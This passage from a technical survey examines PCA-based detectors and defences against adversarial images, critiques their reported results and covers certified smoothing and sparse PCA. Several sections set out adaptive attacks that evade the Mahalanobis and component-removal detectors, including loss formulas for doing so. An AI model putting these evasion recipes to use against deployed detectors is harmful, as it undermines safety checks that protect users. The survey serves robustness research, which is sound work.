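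Two additions improve the detector's results. It first changes the image slightly in the direction that reduces D, which helps separate clean images from abnormal ones. It also computes D at several layers and combines the values with weights learned from clean and adversarial examples.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, connect this score to PCA. If yᵢ is the coefficient of f(x) − μ_c on component i of Σ, and λᵢ is the variance along it, then

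D(x) = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ

This is the squared length of the whitened feature vector. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score is almost the same quantity, but it is computed from pixels, uses no class averages, and sums over only the low-variance principal components.

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the justification because real features do not have the same covariance in every class. They took the 512 components of the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split the sum after the ninth component. The first nine hold about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier using only these nine was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512. A classifier using the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

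The low-variance components were more useful for detection. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the full distance had an AUROC of 93.92%. Components 10 to 512 alone had an AUROC of 94.05%, and the first nine had 88.09%.

This comparison favours the larger group. Whitening gives each squared coefficient an average of 1 on the training images, so 503 of the 512 components account for 98% of the average score, and removing the other nine could hardly change the result. It is more informative that these 503 components detect abnormal images well despite containing so little information about the label.

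The pattern also holds for adversarial images. These are AUROCs for the full detector, with both additions, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, trained on each attack | 99.94% | 99.57% | 91.57% | 95.84% |
| Lee and colleagues, trained on FGSM only | 99.94% | 98.91% | 78.06% | 93.90% |
| Kamoi and Kobayashi, their run of the original | 100.0% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
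| Kamoi and Kobayashi, components 10 to 512, no class averages | 100.0% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 95.3% |

The last row does not always match the original so closely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUROC for DeepFool fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. Using all the components without class averages also gave 73.5%, so the drop came from ignoring the classes rather than from dropping the high-variance components.

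These results are better evidence for a trace than the pixel-based ones. The C&W attack also leaves the trace, on a dataset without blank borders. Lee and colleagues also trained their detector on clean images with added random noise, and Kamoi and Kobayashi counted such images as normal. This kind of control, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment lacked, makes it less likely that the detector responds equally to any noise.

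### Adaptive attacks on the Mahalanobis detector

An attacker cannot use one fixed projection to avoid changing the low-variance components of a hidden layer, because the network's response to a pixel change depends on the image. For a very small change, however, the response is approximately linear. Keeping 503 feature coefficients unchanged then imposes 503 linear equations on the change to the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, which leaves the attacker at least 2,569 independent directions. The attacker has to recompute these directions as the image changes, and a detector that combines several layers adds more equations.

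In practice, an attacker can add a penalty for scores above the detector's threshold τ to the C&W loss and minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(D(x′) − τ, 0))

Carlini and Wagner used a loss of this form against another detector by Feinman and others, which measures how densely training images surround an image in the last hidden layer. On MNIST the attack succeeded, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 they needed no adaptive attack, because 80% of the nearest adversarial images lay in denser regions than the originals. The detector uses Euclidean distance, which gives little weight to the low-variance components. This may be why it missed the kind of images that the Mahalanobis detector catches.

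Lee and colleagues tested their own detector against an attacker with full knowledge of it, but the test was weak. They searched for images with a small Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class and obtained what looked like random noise. The network assigned these images to the chosen class, but the detector still distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the detector is robust. A real attacker would instead start from a photograph, which already has a normal score, and change it slightly.

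Later tests were less favourable. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) reports an adaptive attack with a success rate of up to 80% against MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis detector. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes an attack on medical classifiers that reduced detection accuracy at every layer of a network trained on retinal photographs.

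*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied images altered so that people cannot recognise them but the network still labels them correctly, the reverse of the usual attack. With a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, but an adaptive attacker evaded it with no loss of attack success. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial images because the attacker did not have to keep the change small.

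Researchers still compare new detectors with this one, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual assessment that the detector works well against typical white-box attacks but remains vulnerable to adaptive ones.

### Removing components from a single image

To apply PCA to ImageNet without a huge covariance matrix, Jere and colleagues run it separately on each image, treating the image's rows as data points. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 224 data points with 672 values each, which yields 224 principal components. These components describe how the rows of one photograph differ from each other, so low variance here means little variation among those rows, not among photographs in general.

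The detector then removes components until the network changes its mind:

1. Record the class that the network predicts for the full image.
2. Remove the component with the least variance, rebuild the image from the rest and classify it again.
3. Repeat until the predicted class changes, and let k be the number of components that remain.
4. Record k together with p, the network's probability for the original class at that point.

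If a network still classifies a photograph as a shark with 31 components but not with 30, then k = 30. A label that depends on the broad shapes in a photograph should stay the same after many components are removed, while one that depends on a faint added pattern should change after only a few are removed, which gives a large k.

Jere and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks against C&W, DeepFool and JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels one at a time. For each of the nine combinations of network and attack, they trained a small classifier on the (k, p) points of 100 adversarial images and 128 clean ones. These classifiers averaged 94.81% accuracy on the combination they were trained on and 93.36% on other networks and attacks.

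The first figure may be too high because Jere and colleagues do not describe setting images aside for testing, and their classifier combines 200 decision trees, enough to memorise many of the 228 points. The second figure is more convincing because the adversarial images were new. But all three attacks try to keep the change small by some measure, and the test did not include FGSM or any other attack with a fixed step. The method also needs images with many rows, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not suit MNIST or CIFAR-10.

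### The replication

*PCA as a defense against some adversaries* (Gupte, Banburski and Poggio, 2022) repeats the experiment with two more attacks, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is a variant of the iterative gradient-sign method. It uses a ResNet-18 network and 500 ImageNet photographs, 400 for training the detector and 100 for testing it. Here p is the raw score of the new class instead of the probability of the old one.

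They also tried to recover the correct label with a defence that removes components in the same way and returns the first new class the network predicts. The last column of the table gives a simpler alternative, which returns the class with the second-highest score on the full adversarial image.

| Attack and setting | Detection, logistic regression | Detection, small neural network | Label recovered by removing components | Label recovered by taking the second class |
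|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.03 | 69.5% | 72.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 64.0% | 70.5% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 81.0% | 84.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 79.5% | 82.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 58.5% | 77.0% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool, 0.01 | 83.5% | 86.0% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool, 0.1 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 41.9% | 6.6% |
| C&W | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |

The C&W result held up, but the general claim did not. Gupte and colleagues call the original results highly optimistic. They note that the paper doesn't give its attack settings, which makes the difference in the DeepFool results hard to explain.

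Their own detection figures are only approximate. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the detector was more accurate on the test images than on its training images, in one case by 14.5 percentage points. Normally the opposite happens, so the 100 test images were probably easier than the rest.

The 1.6% recovery rate also comes from a harsh test, FGSM at 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that attack shifts each one by half the full range, which may leave little of the photograph to recover. At 0.03 the shift is about eight grey levels, and the defence still returned the wrong label for more than 70% of images.

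### Why the C&W attack was the easiest to undo

Gupte and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the C&W attack leaving the wrong class barely ahead of the right one. The correct label usually ranks second, so removing a few components is enough to restore it. FGSM changes many class scores at once, so removing components often produces another wrong label.

If this explanation is right, the result has little to do with principal components. Blurring the image slightly or adding a little noise might also push it back across the boundary, and comparing the defence with these changes would show whether PCA matters. The explanation also suggests that an attacker could easily get round the defence by running the C&W attack with a larger κ, which puts the wrong class ahead by a clear margin. Gupte and colleagues report no test of this.

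The explanation fits the other attacks less well. DeepFool also searches for the nearest boundary, but the correct class came second for fewer than 9% of its images. Against PGD at 0.01, removing components recovered the label five times as often as taking the second class did, so the removal does undo some of the attack. Even for C&W, recovery was less reliable on another network, VGG-11, where removing components succeeded for 83.4% of images and taking the second class for 71.6%.

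Gupte and colleagues suspected that an attacker who knew about the defence could bypass it, but they did not try. One way would be to make the wrong label survive the removal of components. Let x′ₖ be the adversarial image rebuilt from its first k row components. The attacker could minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ ℓ(x′ₖ)

where the sum runs over several values of k, down to those at which clean images usually change class. Carlini and Wagner used the same idea when they optimised one image against several randomised copies of a network. How much extra distortion this would take is unknown. It should be more for photographs that keep their correct label with very few components, because the attacker would have to change the broad shapes that those components describe.

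## Later defences that filter, randomise or sparsify the components

Gupte and colleagues did not establish whether removing principal components does more than any other mild filtering. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) had already compared PCA with several other ways of smoothing a photograph.

### PCA against other filters

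Shaham and colleagues filtered each photograph and passed the result to a standard ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3 or Inception-v4, without retraining it. They used PCA in two forms. One treats the rows of a single photograph as data points, as Jere and colleagues later did, and keeps 36 components. The other cuts the photograph into 13-by-13-pixel patches and keeps 13 components of the patches.

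The other filters use fixed patterns instead of patterns computed from the image. A low-pass filter keeps broad waves and suppresses fine ones. Wavelets are short waves, each confined to one part of the image. One wavelet filter keeps only the coarse wavelets, while another, soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient c towards zero by a threshold t:

η(c) = sign(c) · max(|c| − t, 0)

JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of cosine waves, divides the coefficients by constants and rounds the results. Many of the coefficients of the high-frequency waves become zero.

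PCA and the low-pass filter discard the same components however large their coefficients are. Soft-thresholding and JPEG mainly discard small coefficients, so a sharp edge can survive. This probably explains much of the difference in accuracy on clean photographs:

| Filter | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Coarse wavelets | 90.1% | 93.3% |
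| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA on rows | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on patches | 73.0% | 81.1% |

PCA also did worse against most attacks. In the grey-box test, where the attacker had the classifier's gradients but did not know about the filter, JPEG mostly matched or beat every other filter, although soft-thresholding and PCA on patches did better against large FGSM changes. In the black-box test, which used images made for Inception-v3 to attack Inception-v4, neither form of PCA did well against any attack. Poor settings probably don't explain these results, since Shaham and colleagues tuned every filter for the grey-box test.

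Their white-box attacks are weaker than full knowledge of the defence allows. For a fixed linear filter P, as for a projection, the attacker needs the gradient P∇J(Px), where J is the classifier's loss. The first attack uses P∇J(x), which filters the gradient but computes it at the unfiltered image. The second uses ∇J(Px), which computes the gradient at the filtered image but doesn't backpropagate through the filter. Both attacks then take the sign of the result, which puts part of the change into components that the filter removes, and stop after one step.

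JPEG also did best against these two attacks, but that does not make it secure. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, note that several defences based on image transformations fail against white-box attacks, including one by Guo and others that used JPEG.

### Adding noise to the last components

A detector can also use the low-variance components without removing them. Yadav, Mundra and colleagues ran PCA on the CIFAR-10 training images and built a detector called PERT (*Efficient detection of adversarial images*, 2020). PERT adds random noise to the last 1,000 of an image's 3,072 coefficients, turns the result back into pixels and classifies it. It repeats this up to T times and raises an alarm if any noisy copy gets a different label from the original.

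The method assumes that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary, while most clean images do not. These are the shares of images that it flagged:

| T | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Original attack of Szegedy and others | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. A second table in the same paper gives 69.4% for FGSM at T = 10 with the same 1,000 coefficients.

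Increasing the number of copies from five to 25 raised the detection rate for FGSM images from 50% to 75%. The rate would have reached about 97% if every image had the same chance of changing its label with each copy, so some images change label easily while others hardly ever do. The detector is most reliable against the C&W attack, which stops just across the decision boundary. Gupte and colleagues also found this when they removed components.

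All four attacks target only the classifier. Yadav and colleagues remark that their detector does well against an attack that broke simpler PCA defences, but that attack predates the detector and does not target it. An attacker could raise κ in the C&W attack, or optimise the image against many noisy copies at once, as Carlini and Wagner did against the randomised detector by Feinman and others.

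The results also do not show that the low-variance components matter, because noise of the same length in random directions, or in the first 1,000 components, might reveal a nearby boundary equally well.

A faster version, APERT, also measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change. It stops as soon as a running score crosses an upper or lower threshold, which it learns from clean and adversarial images. On an even mix of clean and adversarial images, it needed about two noisy copies per image, compared with 13 to 16 for PERT.

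### Training on the top components

Bhagoji and colleagues compared a network trained on the top components with one trained on the whole image, so the networks differed in both the size of their input and the directions they received. *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022) separates these two factors by starting each network with a linear layer that reduces the image to m numbers. In one version, this layer holds the top m principal components and stays fixed during training. In the second, it holds fixed random directions, and in the third, the network learns the layer along with its other weights.

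They trained fully connected networks with zero to four hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attacked the networks with PGD, using 100 steps and ten random starts. The gradients passed through the first layer, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. This is a much stronger test than the one-step attacks of Shaham and colleagues.

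After ordinary training, the PCA networks resisted attacks better than both alternatives under the L1 (the sum of all pixel changes), L2 and L∞ norms. At least for fully connected networks, the gain therefore depends partly on which directions the first layer keeps, not just on how narrow it is.

Robustness also depended on the number of components, m, and was highest at intermediate values. The MNIST networks tested had 16 to 458 components, which hold 75% to 99.9% of the variance.

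The advantage shrank after adversarial training. Al-Najjar and Megyeri trained a second set of networks on L∞ attacks, and PCA still helped against L1 and L2 attacks. Against L∞ attacks, the type used in training, the PCA networks were only about as robust as those that learned their first layer.

The same paper proposes a version for convolutional networks that turns the m coefficients back into an image, but it tests only fully connected networks. Carlini and Wagner had already tried this design with a convolutional network on MNIST and found that it did not improve robustness.

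### Guarantees from low-rank representations

Attacks can show that a defence fails but cannot prove that it works. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size alters the image's predicted label.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the overall spread of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the share that each label receives. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change shorter than

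r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In practice one estimates the probabilities from samples, which leaves a small chance of error.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which Al-Najjar and Megyeri cite, used PCA to make stronger noise tolerable. Noise in all n pixels has a length of about σ√n. Projecting the image onto r components before classifying it reduces that length to about σ√r. With 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel, σ could rise by a factor of √(1024/200), or about 2.3, without increasing the length of the noise that reaches the classifier.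 In the experiments, about half that factor worked best, so the noise was only about 13% stronger than in the comparison method.

The comparison used a convolutional ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. With the projection, a classifier could reach about 65% accuracy on clean images while its label was guaranteed to be correct for at least 35% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.0. The earlier smoothing method had a clean accuracy of about 50% at the same guarantee. At very small radii, the earlier method was better because the projection loses some information.

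This gain for a convolutional network does not contradict Carlini and Wagner. They compared a projected network with an ordinary one, while Awasthi and colleagues compared two classifiers that were both given very noisy images. Removing components that contain more noise than image can help a network classify such images, even if it doesn't help when there is no noise.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, extended the guarantee to the components that the projection removes. They were responding partly to the failure of a defence that kept only the largest cosine-wave coefficients of an image, which Tramèr and colleagues broke with an adaptive attack. If smoothing guarantees a radius R among the kept components U, the label stays the same for every change δ with

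‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

The part of δ in the removed components can be as large as the limits on pixel values allow, because the classifier never receives it.

On CIFAR-10 with 450 components, the median volume of the guaranteed region was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing. Accuracy was 85.8%, versus 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. Across 3,072 dimensions, a factor of about 2.5 per dimension is enough to produce the difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude in volume. The radius among the kept components was about the same as in ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee against an attacker who changes only those components is about as strong as ordinary smoothing's.

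To show that the extra region matters, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a Wide ResNet that had no projection, changing only the low-variance components. On CIFAR-10, the first 620 components hold 99% of the variance, so the attack was limited to the rest. With an L∞ limit roughly four times that of ordinary PGD, it succeeded about as often. Random noise of the same size was much less successful, and people could still easily recognise the altered photographs.

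The low-variance components alone are therefore enough to fool this convolutional network, but restricting the attack to them increases the required L∞ distortion fourfold. They make up about 80% of all components, so if the network's gradient were spread evenly across the components, the same restriction would raise the distortion required for an L2 attack by only 12%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a change confined to certain components usually cannot move every pixel by the maximum amount. Pfrommer and colleagues had also trained the network on images with random noise, which may have made it rely less on fine detail.

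### Novelty detection

Removing most components may do less harm in a task that needs less information. A one-class novelty detector learns from a single kind of image, such as the digit 8, and has to flag everything else. The usual design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. A large rebuilding error marks the image as novel. An attacker tries to raise this error for familiar images and lower it for novel ones.

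Lo and colleagues applied PCA to the code, which is a grid with a list of numbers at each position. Their module, PrincipaLS, first replaces each list with its coefficient on a single component, then keeps eight components of the resulting map. They expected this to do little harm because the detector needs to rebuild only the familiar class, whereas a classifier must preserve the differences between all its classes. Losing information about other classes even helps, because novel images are then rebuilt badly and are easier to flag.

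They tested this explanation by putting the module into a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10. With adversarial training alone, the network was 83.3% accurate on clean images and 51.2% under PGD attack. Adding PrincipaLS with one component for the lists reduced these figures to 36.0% and 30.6%. With 64 components, the figures were 72.7% and 48.3%, still lower than without the module.

In novelty detection on MNIST, adding the module to adversarial training raised the average AUROC under PGD from 0.357 to 0.706 without reducing performance on clean images. In this task, keeping more components reduced robustness, and with 64 components the AUROC under attack was 0.557.

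The CIFAR-10 results are much less useful. PrincipaLS raised the AUROC under PGD from 0.145 to 0.246, which is still worse than random guessing (0.5). Even on clean images, its AUROC was only 0.577.

Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks tailored to the module. One was designed to make the code pass through PCA unchanged, and the other to push it away from the clean image's code. Both did worse than ordinary PGD, whose gradients already pass through the module. This rules out two ideas for a better attack, but adding a goal that competes with the main one would weaken an attack on almost any model.

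### Sparse PCA

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) changes the components themselves by using sparse PCA, whereas the defences described so far differ in how many components they keep and what they do with the rest. An ordinary principal component usually gives some weight to nearly every pixel that varies. Sparse PCA is designed to find components that use few pixels and still capture as much variance as possible.

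Let S be the covariance matrix and let each row of W be one component. PCA and sparse PCA both maximise the captured variance, trace(WSWᵀ), using rows of length 1. PCA also requires the rows to be at right angles to each other, while sparse PCA limits the sum of the absolute values of all entries in W. A tight limit forces most entries to zero. On MNIST, Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or roughly 39 of 784 pixels.

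Their argument for robustness starts with a linear classifier whose score is uᵀWx + b. Its weights on the pixels are Wᵀu. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. An image whose score is a distance m from zero is therefore safe up to

ε = m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

For L2 attacks, the limit is m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂, the usual formula for a linear classifier. Sparsity helps if it makes these norms smaller.

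Sparsity helps against L∞ attacks because it reduces the sum of a component's absolute weights, which limits how far a given change per pixel can move the coefficient. If a component of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels, each weight is 1/28 and the sum is 28. If it spreads its weight evenly over 39 pixels, the sum is about 6.2, so the same change per pixel can move the coefficient less than a quarter as far. Awasthi and colleagues had used this effect in 2020 to turn L2 guarantees into L∞ guarantees. With sparse PCA, they reduced the conversion factor between the two guarantees on CIFAR-10 from 55.4 to 30.2, although their L∞ limit applied to cosine-wave coefficients instead of pixels.

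The advantage can disappear when a classifier combines many components. If twenty sparse components each use a different 39 pixels, a score that adds them with equal weights depends on almost every pixel. If the score's weight vector has length 1, the weights again sum to about 28. Steunou and colleagues used 100 to 200 components, so sparse rows alone do not guarantee a small ‖Wᵀu‖₁, which also depends on whether the components concentrate on the same pixels.

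The argument fails for L2 attacks. Steunou and colleagues state that zeros in W reduce both norms, but every row has length 1 in both methods, so the squared entries of W have the same total and sparsity only moves weight from some pixels to others. With ordinary PCA, ‖Wᵀu‖₂ always equals ‖u‖₂ because the rows are at right angles. The rows in sparse PCA need not be, and when they aren't, some u make ‖Wᵀu‖₂ larger than ‖u‖₂. For two rows with a dot product of 0.5, it can be up to about 22% larger. The general L2 bound for sparse PCA is therefore never better than the one for PCA, and usually worse.

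The guarantee also depends on the margin m. Sparse components capture less variance, which could bring images closer to the decision boundary. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the margins stayed competitive in practice.

### The margin over ordinary PCA

Steunou and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits and telling airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images (10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing). For each number of components, they trained one network on ordinary principal components and one on sparse ones. The two had nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

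They attacked each of the two with FGSM, 40-step PGD and a 20-step method that adds momentum to the gradient. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence in all three attacks. A fourth attack, Square, used no gradients. It changed random squares of the image and checked the network's output up to 5,000 times.

On MNIST, an FGSM step of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of the PCA networks to below 80%, while the sparse networks stayed above 95%. At 0.2, the sparse networks were still about 70% accurate, and the PCA networks were close to chance. The gap was even wider for the two iterative attacks. Accuracies were lower on the airplanes and frogs, but sparse PCA still had a clear advantage, except against the Square attack, where its advantage was slight.

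The L2 results on MNIST are much less informative. Steunou and colleagues tested distortions only up to 0.20, and sparse and ordinary PCA did about equally well at the smaller ones. These changes are very small if pixels run from 0 to 1. Bhagoji and colleagues needed a distortion of 1.0 to fool their undefended fully connected network on about 65% of digits. The range suits the CIFAR-10 photographs better because networks are easier to fool on them, and sparse PCA had a clear L2 advantage there. The general L2 bound does not explain that advantage, so it must come from the particular weights the networks learned or from larger margins.

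These experiments do not address Carlini and Wagner's objection that an undefended convolutional network may be more robust than a defended fully connected one. Steunou and colleagues compare sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA and test no undefended network of either kind. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, an FGSM step of 0.11 fooled an undefended fully connected network on 90% of the digits it had classified correctly, which suggests that sparse PCA would at least beat a network of that kind. But the two papers use different networks, and this result does not cover convolutional ones.

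Running the C&W attack on a sparse-PCA network would give a mean distortion to compare with Carlini and Wagner's figure for an undefended MNIST network. A more direct test would be to rebuild each image from its sparse components and train a convolutional network on the rebuilt images. The rows of the sparse component matrix W can overlap, so multiplying by WᵀW would distort the image. The correct projection is Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

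Steunou and colleagues list larger networks and broader datasets as future work. A gain on digits and small grey photographs of two classes is weak evidence about modern image models, which work with large colour photographs and many more classes.

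## What the failures show about the low-variance account of vulnerability

Removing low-variance components helped linear classifiers a great deal, small fully connected networks somewhat, and ordinary convolutional networks hardly at all. In every case, an attacker could still fool the classifier through the remaining components. These failures are mainly evidence against the claim that vulnerability requires low-variance components, and they don't rule out that those components contribute to it.

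### What a trace and a successful attack can show

An ordinary attack follows the gradient, so it changes every component the classifier responds to, including those the attack doesn't need. If a CIFAR-10 network responds equally along all components, an attacker who avoids the ones that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector examines needs only 11% more distortion. The claim that attacks leave a trace in the low-variance components can therefore be true, and a detector can catch ordinary attacks there, even if the attacks hardly depend on those components.

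The claim that attacks need the low-variance components fails for convolutional networks. Carlini and Wagner fooled one on MNIST through the top components alone, with no extra distortion, and Pfrommer and colleagues fooled one on CIFAR-10 through the low-variance components alone. Neither group seems indispensable to an attacker.

None of this refutes the sensitivity claim. An attack that changes only a still succeeds against the earlier classifier with the score a + 100b, and we can see the classifier's extreme sensitivity to b only by comparing that attack's distortion with the distortion of an unrestricted attack. Experiments that retrain a network on projected images don't make this comparison, because they replace the network whose sensitivity we want to measure.

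The best evidence of over-sensitivity comes from linear models. In these models, the smallest change that fools the model has an exact formula, and Bhagoji and colleagues saw the weights grow as the standard deviation of the components fell. This evidence may not carry over to deep networks, which need their own measurements. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that, according to Tanay and Griffin, linear classifiers are often not vulnerable at all, and that when they are, the altered images look very different from those that fool deep networks.

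### When frequency can stand in for principal components

Many of those measurements use frequencies instead of principal components. An image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency).

Waves and principal components coincide if the covariance of two pixels depends only on their positions relative to each other, not on where they are in the image. For a single row of pixels whose ends join up, the covariance of pixels p and q is then r(p − q). Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency ω gives

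Σ_q r(p − q) e^(iωq) = [ Σ_d r(d) e^(−iωd) ] · e^(iωp)

which is the same wave times a number. Every wave is therefore an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the number in brackets is the variance of the data along it. In photographs this variance falls as the waves get finer, so the high frequencies are the low-variance components.

Collections of photographs approximately meet the condition. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), the set of cosine waves that JPEG uses, is a standard approximation to PCA for such images. MNIST does not meet the condition, because the ink is in the middle and the borders are blank. A single border pixel contains every frequency equally, so no frequency test can isolate the components behind the perfect detection results on MNIST. Colour is another complication, because photographs vary more in brightness than in colour, so a broad colour pattern can have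 less variance than a finer brightness pattern.

### Sensitivity by frequency

Several groups, including Yin and others in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), described networks as unusually robust at certain frequencies. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. They kept a network fixed, restricted the DeepFool attack to one narrow band of frequencies at a time, and measured how far each image was from the decision boundary within that band. All the bands had the same number of directions, so a short distance in a band means the network is sensitive to those frequencies.

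The distances were short at low frequencies and long at high ones for a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but fairly uniform for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. So the first two networks were most sensitive where the data vary most, the opposite of what the low-variance account suggests. Given the MNIST result, projection probably did not help Carlini and Wagner's convolutional network because such a network hardly responds to fine patterns.

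Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused this sensitivity by swapping the low and high frequencies of every training image and training new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact reversal of the old one. The sensitivity therefore depends largely on the data.

The uniform result on CIFAR-10 is more consistent with the low-variance account than it appears. If a network responds equally along every component, about 80% of its squared gradient lies in the low-variance components that Pfrommer and colleagues attacked, because there are so many of them, even though together they hold only 1% of the variance.

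A second experiment on CIFAR-10 gives the best evidence of over-sensitivity in a convolutional network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues filtered the training images to keep only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies. A network trained from scratch on these images was 89.67% accurate on ordinary test images, so the filtering lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. But a network trained on ordinary images was only 27.45% accurate on filtered ones. A network can therefore classify well with little information from the high frequencies, but one that has learned from them depends on them heavily. The experiment is limited as evidence about attacks, because filtering changes an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does and produces images unlike any in the training set.

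Adversarial training lengthened the distances most at high frequencies on all three datasets. This fits the conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes a tilt along low-variance directions. The CIFAR-10 network became insensitive to high frequencies even though the attacks it trained on had almost all their energy in the low frequencies.

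### Random noise and the variance of clean images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, correlated sensitivity with variance directly. Their attack uses only the classifier's top label, so it benefits from a good guess at the starting direction. To find one, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, separated brightness from two colour channels, divided each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and wrote each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. They then added random noise to one pattern at a time, in all blocks, and recorded how much the classifier's loss rose. The table gives the correlation across the 64 patterns between this rise and each pattern's variance in clean images.

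| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Colour (Cb) | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Colour (Cr) | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Most of the correlations are positive, so the networks were more sensitive to the patterns along which clean images vary more. For the brightness channel of ResNet-50, however, the correlation is 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.80). Liu, Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the correlation as strong for both standard networks, ViT-B-32 and ResNet-50. The exception matters because all the networks were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

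The attack draws its starting direction at random, giving each pattern the same variance it has in the clean image. ResNet-50 changed its label at an average L2 distance of 28.9 along such directions, compared with 49.4 for ordinary Gaussian noise. Both distances are much larger than those of an optimised attack. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2.27 for the C&W attack in its own tests.

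That gap shows why random noise is a poor guide to adversarial sensitivity. The correlations describe the average response to each pattern, while an attacker looks for the worst case. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 784 blocks, so noise in one pattern of one channel can point in 784 independent directions. A random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A network could therefore respond steeply to one particular arrangement of a fine pattern, and this test would barely detect it.

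The small blocks also limit the test. Only one of the 64 patterns, the one that is constant across the block, represents shapes much larger than 8 pixels, and the rest all describe fairly fine detail. This may be why ResNet-50 shows no correlation for brightness here, even though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same architecture far more sensitive to the broadest waves than to the finest.

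### Sensitivity and usefulness

The sensitivity claim requires that a network respond to low-variance components and that the response be excessive. Measuring the response tests only the first part, because a low-variance component can be very useful, and a strong response to it may then be appropriate.

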